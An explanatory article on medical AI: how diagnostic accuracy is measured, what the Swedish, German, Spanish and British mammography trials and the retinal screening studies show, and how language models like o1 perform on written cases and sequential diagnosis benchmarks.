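# Medical AI for Diagnosis and Round-the-Clock Advice: Benefits, Error Rates and Equity of Access

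## What kinds of medical AI are there, and how is accuracy measured?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, such as a scan, a clinic note or a typed description of symptoms, and returns a finding or advice. For years developers built each system for a single job, usually detecting one disease in one type of image. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose, so the same model can suggest a diagnosis, draft a referral letter and answer a worried parent's question in the middle of the night. Both types are now in use, and a good result for one is poor evidence about the other. It helps to sort medical AI systems by who makes the final decision.

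### Who decides

Image readers analyse pictures such as X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, and usually a doctor still makes the decision. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists to read. A few systems issue a result without a doctor reading the image. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized one of them, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina). It was the first medical device to do this with no person interpreting the image, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). A family doctor's office can run it without an eye specialist on site, and a specialist sees only the patients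 it flags.

Clinical decision support tools give suggestions or warnings to a clinician, who makes the decision. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one such tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. As the clinician filled in the patient's electronic record, an LLM checked the entries and displayed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns. The clinician could accept, change or ignore the suggestions.

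Patients interact directly with patient-facing AI. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Users still decide for themselves whether a symptom such as chest pain can wait, and no clinician sees the conversation unless they share it.

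### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a yes-or-no test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Most tests produce a score, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, and a change that raises one measure usually lowers the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prostate cancer measure that combines a blood test with the size of the gland. A low cut-off caught 98% of serious cancers but cleared only 16% of the men without one. A higher cut-off caught 72% and cleared 57%.

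A sensitivity figure on its own is nearly useless, because software that flagged everyone as ill would score 100%. Researchers report the area under the curve (AUC) when they want a single number that covers every possible cut-off. AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

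Someone who has just had a positive result wants to know how likely they are to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. For example, if a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people, about 180 of 260 positive results will be correct when 20% of the group have the disease, but only about 9 of 108 when 1% do.

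| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| True alarms | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

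where prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease. The test is identical in both columns, and it is right about 90% of people both times. Yet in the second group an alarm is wrong eleven times out of twelve. Overall accuracy hides this completely. A program that cleared all 1,000 people in the second group would be 99% accurate and would find nobody, which is why McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn against relying on plain accuracy when a condition is rare.

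Doctors find this hard too. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. If an AI tool that did well in a hospital clinic, where many patients are ill, is used among the general public, a far larger share of its alarms will be false. Its reassurances, however, will more often be right, because fewer people are ill. In the 1% group, 891 of the 892 people whom the test clears are well, so a chatbot that reassured nearly everybody could look excellent on average while failing the few people who most needed help.

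### Lists of diagnoses, and urgency

Clinicians usually start with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and then ask questions or order tests to narrow it. Studies of LLMs often score such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k entries. Triage is the separate task of deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent.

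Suppose a 34-year-old woman types that she has been short of breath since yesterday, a week after a long flight, and that her right calf aches. She has a blood clot in the lung, which can kill within hours. One model lists a chest infection, asthma, anxiety, a clot in the lung and a strained muscle, in that order, and advises her to rest and see a doctor if she feels no better in a week. The right diagnosis is fourth, so the answer counts as correct under top-5 accuracy but not top-3 accuracy, and she could die if she followed the advice. Another model omits the clot, lists a collapsed lung first, and advises her to go to an emergency department immediately. Its answer counts as wrong under top-5 accuracy, but she would probably survive if she followed the advice.

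Top-5 accuracy is a more sensible measure when a doctor reads the list than when a patient does. A doctor who sees a blood clot listed fourth can order a scan, but a patient alone at home has no good way of knowing that the fourth item is the one to worry about.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about medical AI can be ranked by how closely it measures what patients care about, and the closer kinds usually cost more. The least direct evidence comes from exam questions, which are cheap, make models easy to compare, and can show that a model has broad medical knowledge. They can't show much else, because the question supplies every relevant fact and often the possible answers. They also no longer distinguish good models from each other. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, found that leading models scored 84–90% on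 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A high score may also reflect memory if the questions were in the model's training text.

Vignettes, written descriptions of a patient, test whether a model can reason from symptoms to a diagnosis. Their weakness is that someone has already interviewed the patient and kept the details that matter. Gong and colleagues cite work in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on vignettes to 62.7% when the information came out in conversation. Their review also reports scores of 45–69% on tests modelled on clinical practice. Those tests use different tasks and scoring from the exams, so the gap between the two doesn't measure one model's drop in performance.

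Testing a model on past records shows how it handles real patients, with vague complaints and badly written notes. Researchers know how each case turned out, so they can score the model against the outcome. One risk is leakage, where the record contains clues to the diagnosis. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in records that already show the patient receiving antibiotics. A subtler problem is that a record contains only what a clinician thought to ask and write down. Nobody acts on the model's output, so this step can't show whether the model affects care.

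The next step is supervised use with real patients, where a clinician checks the output as cases arrive. (In a "silent" deployment, the software runs on live cases but its output does not influence treatment.) Supervised use shows how well the system handles unselected patients and how often a human has to intervene. Without a comparison group, it cannot show that patients did better than they would have without the system.

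A randomized trial assigns people, clinicians or clinics by chance to use a tool or not, so that the groups are comparable. Many such trials measure decisions, such as whether clinicians reached the right diagnosis or patients chose the right level of care. A clear result is strong evidence that the tool changes decisions, but it doesn't establish that anyone ends up healthier, because patients may not fill the prescription, many illnesses clear up untreated, and another clinician may catch a mistake later. Only a randomized trial of health outcomes, such as deaths, hospital stays or persistent symptoms, can show whether a tool improves health. These trials are the hardest to run because serious outcomes are rare in ordinary clinics, so a trial needs a great many patients, and because, as McKinney and colleagues point out, many things besides the AI affect a measure like mortality. Even a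 good trial covers only one model in one health system.

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 were randomized trials that followed real patients forward in time.

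### Reading a trial's result

Trials often report an odds ratio. If 20 of 100 patients get worse under ordinary care and 10 of 100 get worse when their clinicians use AI, the odds of getting worse are 20 to 80 (0.25) and 10 to 90 (0.11). Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The risk halved, so the odds ratio makes the effect look a little larger than it was. When the event is rare, the odds ratio and the ratio of the risks are nearly the same.

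A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In the Kenyan trial, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Because the range includes 1, the trial did not demonstrate a benefit. People often mistake this for proof that there is no benefit, which the trial did not demonstrate either.

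Sometimes a new method only has to match the old one, perhaps because it saves staff time. Researchers then run a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, then check that the worse end of the confidence interval stays within that margin. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used this design for the MASAI trial. They counted interval cancers, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports that this met the margin. The result rules out AI-supported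 screening being much worse but doesn't show whether it is better. The margin is worth checking in any such trial, because a generous one will let a worse method pass.

### Why trials lag behind models, and how to read them

Once researchers choose a model for a trial, they have to write a protocol, get ethical approval, recruit patients, follow them up and get through peer review, while companies keep releasing new models. The Kenyan trial, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, enrolled its last patient on July 16, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The paper came out in June 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues ask readers to treat its results as a "temporal benchmark".

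That was fast for the field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average lag between a model's release and a medical study of it grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was 3 months. Publication delays explain only part of the lag. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) found that, across 1,845 evaluations of LLMs, many of them medical, the newest model was typically 299 days old when a journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days.

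Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomized trials more to the choice of model than to trial length. In their data, 62% of randomized trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other studies. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on 22 trials, and slow trials could be more likely to end up in the discontinued group because they are slow. A team that picked an up-to-date model in 2023 and published in 2025 may have seen its developer stop updating that family in the meantime. Trial length probably matters more than this explanation allows.

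Readers of a 2026 paper should therefore look first for the exact model version and the test date. The publication date is a poor guide to a model's age. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) records three preprints, all posted on July 15, 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. A family name isn't enough, because "GPT-4" covered several versions. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Half of the randomized trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined did not specify a version.

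Gringras (2026) estimates in *Frontier Lag* that about half of abstracts evaluating LLMs draw their conclusions about "AI" in general. If a study tested a 2024 model, its conclusion is better read as applying to that model.

Error rates go out of date quickly. If a 2024 model missed a third of emergencies, that rate applies to that model and is a good reason to test the current one. Newer models usually do better, though the prime-number result is a reason not to assume so. Findings about people should last longer, because patients may go on leaving out the symptom that matters, and clinicians may go on dismissing red warnings, however good the models get. Rerunning an old study is often impossible because the model has been withdrawn. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found that 42% of the model mentions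 they tracked in biomedical papers involved a model that its developer had already withdrawn at publication or would withdraw within two years.

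## How accurate is AI at reading medical images?

Researchers who test image-reading software usually know exactly which version they used, so their results are easier to interpret than most results about chatbots. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, raised no more false alarms and read far fewer scans. The evidence on retinal photographs is also decent, though the studies are smaller. Software also reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, mostly where radiologists are scarce. A program that does well in one clinic can do much worse in another, and a British test of Google's mammogram reader measured the size of this drop.

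### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Nearly all of these scans are of healthy women, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

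In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a program called Transpara (version 1.7.0) gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans scoring 8 or more, they first looked without any marks, and could then see marks over suspicious spots. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist always made the final decision. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI-supported group or the standard group.

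The AI's scores separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones well. In an early analysis of 80,000 women, about three-quarters of the AI group's scans (30,464) scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. That may be an undercount, since a radiologist who sees a low score might look less carefully. The 490 scans scored as riskiest contained 136 of the 244 cancers that screening found in the group.

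In the whole trial, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Radiologists recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without, and 30% of those recalled with AI had cancer, against 26% without. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 against 109,692. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the early data that, at 50 scans an hour, AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

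The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because finding more cancers doesn't help if the extra ones would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, often because the woman has felt a lump. Some grow quickly after the scan, but others were already visible on it. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

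After two years of follow-up, Gommers and colleagues report rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

### Did AI cut interval cancers by 12%?

The 12% in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* comes from the ratio of those two rates, 0.88. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also described a 12% reduction. The trial did not establish a reduction, because if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. A count of roughly 90 rare events typically varies by 9 or 10 through chance alone, and the two groups differed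 by 11.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it aimed only to show that screening with AI was not worse than standard screening by more than a set margin. The researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the reading time saved. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI narrowly passed. A health service that gave more weight to missed cancers could reasonably want a tighter margin.

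*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that their study "was not powered to show superiority", meaning that it was too small to reliably show that AI was better. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). This is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these numbers without a statistical test.

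The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected plus interval, that screening found, so finding more cancers at screening raises it whether or not the women needed them found. The two kinds total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Because the women were assigned at random, about as many should have had cancer in each group, and most of the 65 extra are probably cancers that women in the comparison group also have but nobody has found yet. Finding these early is the purpose of screening if they would have become dangerous, but it is overdiagnosis, and leads to needless treatment, if they would never have caused trouble. In the extreme case where all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 of 355, or 77%, and remove about half of the gain.

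Many of the 76 extra cancers that screening found with AI were probably worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began. In situ cancers are the main worry for overdiagnosis, especially the low-grade ones, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade, and about half of the in situ increase was high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because if AI found cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group.

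Nobody knows yet whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths, and the trial was too small and too short to tell. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. They used one program and one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single centre read all the scans. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and less experienced readers might do worse alone. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software over time. Other researchers have raised a similar concern about the skills of endoscopists.

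### Germany, Spain and Britain

The German PRAIM study was over four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Staff of Vara, which makes the software, were among the authors. The program tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the scan clear, so it did not influence the first reading of those scans. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or dismiss the alert. Alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the program had tagged as normal.

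Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags before deciding. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not at first zoom in on all four images together. That left a larger share of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to land in either group. Before the correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Afterwards it was 6.7 and 5.7, or 17.6% higher with AI. The recall rate went from clearly higher with AI to slightly lower. The correction held up in simulations and other checks, but the results depend on it, and MASAI needed no such correction.

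The extra cancers in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women) were also more often in situ, at about 60%, compared with fewer than a third in MASAI. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8% in PRAIM, but the confidence interval (−4.3% to 21.3%) includes no increase. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM, the German study. Interval cancer figures would help to resolve it, but they require two to three years of follow-up.

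Both studies kept at least one radiologist on every scan, but a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, let the software label low-risk scans as normal by itself. Two radiologists read the others with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the same share of recalls turned out to be cancer. The software therefore did not find the extra cancers by flagging scans indiscriminately, although more healthy women were recalled.

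| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Córdoba, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of comparison | Random assignment | Radiologists' choice, with statistical correction | Paired: both methods on the same women |
| Radiologists per low-risk scan | One | Two | None |
| Cancers found per 1,000, AI v no AI | 6.4 v 5.0 | 6.7 v 5.7 | 7.3 v 6.3 |
| Recalls | 2.1% v 1.9% | 3.7% v 3.8% | 14.8% more with AI |
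| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | No direct comparison | 63.6% lower |

British programmes have mostly considered using AI in place of the second reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this on the past scans of 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) centres. When readings needed arbitration, radiologists made the final decision, as they normally would. The combination was non-inferior to two human readers, but the arbitrating radiologists overruled the software on some women it had correctly flagged, whose cancers surfaced later. In Scotland, an evaluation involving the software's maker found that AI increased cancer detection by 10.4%, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education.

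A much larger trial, EDITH, is recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will last three years and cost £10 million. Interval cancers are more common in Britain because women wait three years between screens. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of about 2.9 per 1,000 in NHS records. If EDITH splits its women into two equal groups and follows them long enough, it might be just large enough to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers.

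### Retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy causes no symptoms in its early stages, and timely care can prevent most cases of severe vision loss, so people with diabetes need regular retinal photographs. Thailand has tested AI for reading these photographs in its national screening program. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, summarize the results for 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The software read the photographs on the spot and issued referrals, and retina specialists reviewed its readings as a safety check. For sight-threatening retinopathy, its accuracy was 94.7%, sensitivity 91.4% and specificity 95.4%. These are good figures for routine clinics, but the software still missed about nine of every 100 patients whose sight was threatened, which is a strong reason to keep the specialist review. Patients also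 benefit from a correct referral only if they go to the appointment.

The software in a newer Italian study seems to have done better. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a program called DAIRET on 1,051 patients at a hospital diabetes clinic in Lodi between April and December 2025. An ophthalmologist who could not see the software's results graded the same photographs. The software flagged every patient with referable disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy that needs a specialist, for a sensitivity of 100%.

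There were only 25 such patients, though, and the confidence interval runs from 86.3% to 100%. The lower limit is 86.3% because software that caught that share of cases would have only about a 2.5% chance (0.863^25) of catching all 25, which is the conventional cutoff for calling a result too unlikely. Software that missed one case in ten would catch all 25 about 7% of the time. Raising the lower limit to 99% would have required a perfect run of roughly 370 cases. At Lodi, where 2.4% of patients had referable disease, that means photographing over 15,000 people.

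With numbers this small, missing records could noticeably change the result. Fifteen patients whom the software cleared had no complete ophthalmologist's report, so they were left out of the calculation. If one of them had referable disease, sensitivity would drop from 100% to 96%, and if three did, to 89%. None of the 1,051 patients had severe retinopathy, so the study did not test the software on the most dangerous cases. Its sensitivity for retinopathy of any grade was 59.5%. The Thai figure of 91.4% may well be a more reliable guide than 100% to what a clinic should expect, though the two studies used different programs and different definitions of serious disease.

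### Why accuracy drops in a new setting

Developers train an image reader on many thousands of images with known diagnoses, until images of ill patients tend to score higher than images of healthy people. They then choose a cut-off score. Both the scoring and the cut-off suit the developers' images, and a new clinic's images can differ from those in several ways.

Mammography machines differ in their detectors and image processing, so they produce different pictures of the same breast, and the software may score those pictures differently. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer.

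Image quality may be worse, and a blurred or dark photograph can hide damage or look like damage. DAIRET has no category for unreadable photographs, so it classified the poor ones too, mostly as suspected disease. In another screening program that Zhang and colleagues describe, specialists reviewed any photograph that the software could not grade.

The patients may also differ. DAIRET flagged all 25 moderate cases but only 85 of 160 mild ones. A clinic that sees mostly early disease would therefore measure a much lower sensitivity for retinopathy than one with many advanced cases, even with the same software and camera. Specificity was lower in patients under 65 and in those with type 1 diabetes.

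The disease may also be rarer, so a larger share of positive results are false. Only 25 of the 271 patients whom DAIRET flagged had referable disease, a positive predictive value of 9.2%. In a specialist clinic where a third of patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 68%.

Some apparent drops in accuracy come from how researchers count cases. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software on mammograms from 115,973 British women. Its sensitivity was 91% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, and 54% when they also counted every cancer diagnosed in the next 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity on the longer count was lower, at 44%.

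From November 2023 to February 2024, the same researchers ran the software silently at 12 screening sites in London, using cut-offs chosen from images taken around 2016. Within about two weeks it was clear that the software was flagging far too many women. It flagged 11.3% at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first human reader recalled 5.3%. The software still ranked the scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so the problem was the cut-off. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to newer machines, a different mix of cases, and human readers who had become more selective over the eight years.

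Raising the cut-off lowered the software's recall rate to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both. Only recall rates were available to guide the choice of cut-off, because missed cancers take years to appear. Screening found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the test, too few to show whether the software missed more cancers at the new cut-off.

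Other programs have the same problem as Google's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, puts the average AUC of AI reading mammograms alone at about 0.89, but estimates that the figure in a new screening programme could plausibly fall between 0.73 and 0.96. Neither publication year nor study design explained the spread, so a hospital cannot predict its own result and has to test the software on its own scans.

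## How well do language models diagnose from written cases?

Given a complete written case, LLMs now usually name the right disease, and in several comparisons they have done so more often than doctors. They are weaker at other parts of good care, such as recommending every test that matters and noticing that a key fact is missing. The best evidence for their strengths is a study published in *Science* in April 2026. Several of the same researchers also helped build the benchmark that provides much of the evidence for the weaknesses.

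### The *Science* study

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, early "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Five used written cases and o1-preview, released in September 2024. The sixth used real emergency patients' records and the full o1, released that December.

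The first experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor reasons aloud through a difficult case before colleagues reveal the answer. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these conferences since the 1950s. O1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 of the cases that other researchers had already given to GPT-4, o1-preview's list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where that question applied.

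The journal's cases are published, so the model might have seen some of them in training. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its performance on cases from before and after its training cut-off. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is only weak reassurance, because the percentages imply about 34 later cases, too few to detect a modest boost from memory.

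The most quoted result comes from five cases about what to do next for a patient. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians using ordinary references, though the physicians' scores came from an earlier study with different graders. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, points out that the marking scheme mostly adds points and rarely takes them away. One question offers 19 points over 22 items, with no penalty for needless tests. A model that writes long answers will collect more of those points than a doctor who lists only the three steps worth taking. In one of the journal cases, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient with Crohn's disease, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

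This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, but it can't explain everything.

o1-preview's lead was smaller on tests that reward long answers less. On six cases that researchers have never publicly released, it scored 97% and physicians 74%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor should always consider, it did not do significantly better than physicians or GPT-4.

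### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment avoids most of these problems because the physicians and the models worked on the same patients and the same graders marked both. The team randomly selected patients whom doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had admitted from the emergency room to a medical ward or intensive care. The researchers copied each patient's record as it stood at three moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission. At the nurse's assessment, the record held little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's notes. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail.

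From the same text, o1, GPT-4o and two attending (fully qualified, senior) physicians each listed up to five diagnoses. Software reduced every list to plain disease names to hide its origin. Two other physicians, who had read the whole record including follow-up visits, then graded the lists without knowing who wrote them. The graders mostly answered that they couldn't tell the source, and one guessed it correctly only 15.2% of the time and the other 3.1%.

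| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | First nurse assessment | After emergency doctor's examination | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At the first assessment, o1 included the correct diagnosis among its five for 51 of the 76 patients, and the two physicians did so for 42 and 38. By admission, o1 led the better physician by two patients. The 67.1% success rate for o1 at the first assessment counts a correct diagnosis anywhere among the five, so allenlimd is wrong to report that o1 put the right answer first that often.

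The model's advantage over the physicians was largest when the least information was available, which is when a second opinion might help most. But the physicians were internists, and diagnosing a patient who has just arrived is closer to an emergency doctor's job. Every patient was also ill enough to be admitted. A model that diagnosed something serious in everyone would do well on such a group, and the study can't show how the model would perform on patients doctors send home.

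The experiment used only text from one academic hospital, and nobody treated a patient on the model's advice. Emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs care first and what to do immediately, and Brodeur and colleagues call their task a proof of concept. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds that the study did not examine which patients the model failed, so its errors might cluster among older people or those with unusual symptoms. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the result shows the models' diagnostic skill is not an artefact of tidy vignettes, but he does not think it shows that deploying them improves care. Randomized trials have separately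 tested whether doctors do better with a model's help.

### When the model has to ask

In all of these experiments, someone else had already gathered the facts. In sequential diagnosis, the person or program starts with a sentence or two and must decide what to find out. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises of this kind.

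One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near her tonsils. Antibiotics have not helped. The player can ask a question, order a specific test, or end the game by giving a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the player requests. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work". If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because in early trials the reply "not available" revealed that the player was on the wrong track. Each visit costs $300, and each test costs roughly what a large US health system charged in 2023. A third model compares the final answer with the true diagnosis and counts it as correct if treatment would be largely the same.

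The researchers also built MAI-DxO, an orchestrator that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model alone focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and gave the wrong diagnosis. With MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, confirmed the diagnosis with a cheap test, and spent $795.

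| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with orchestrator, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with orchestrator, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

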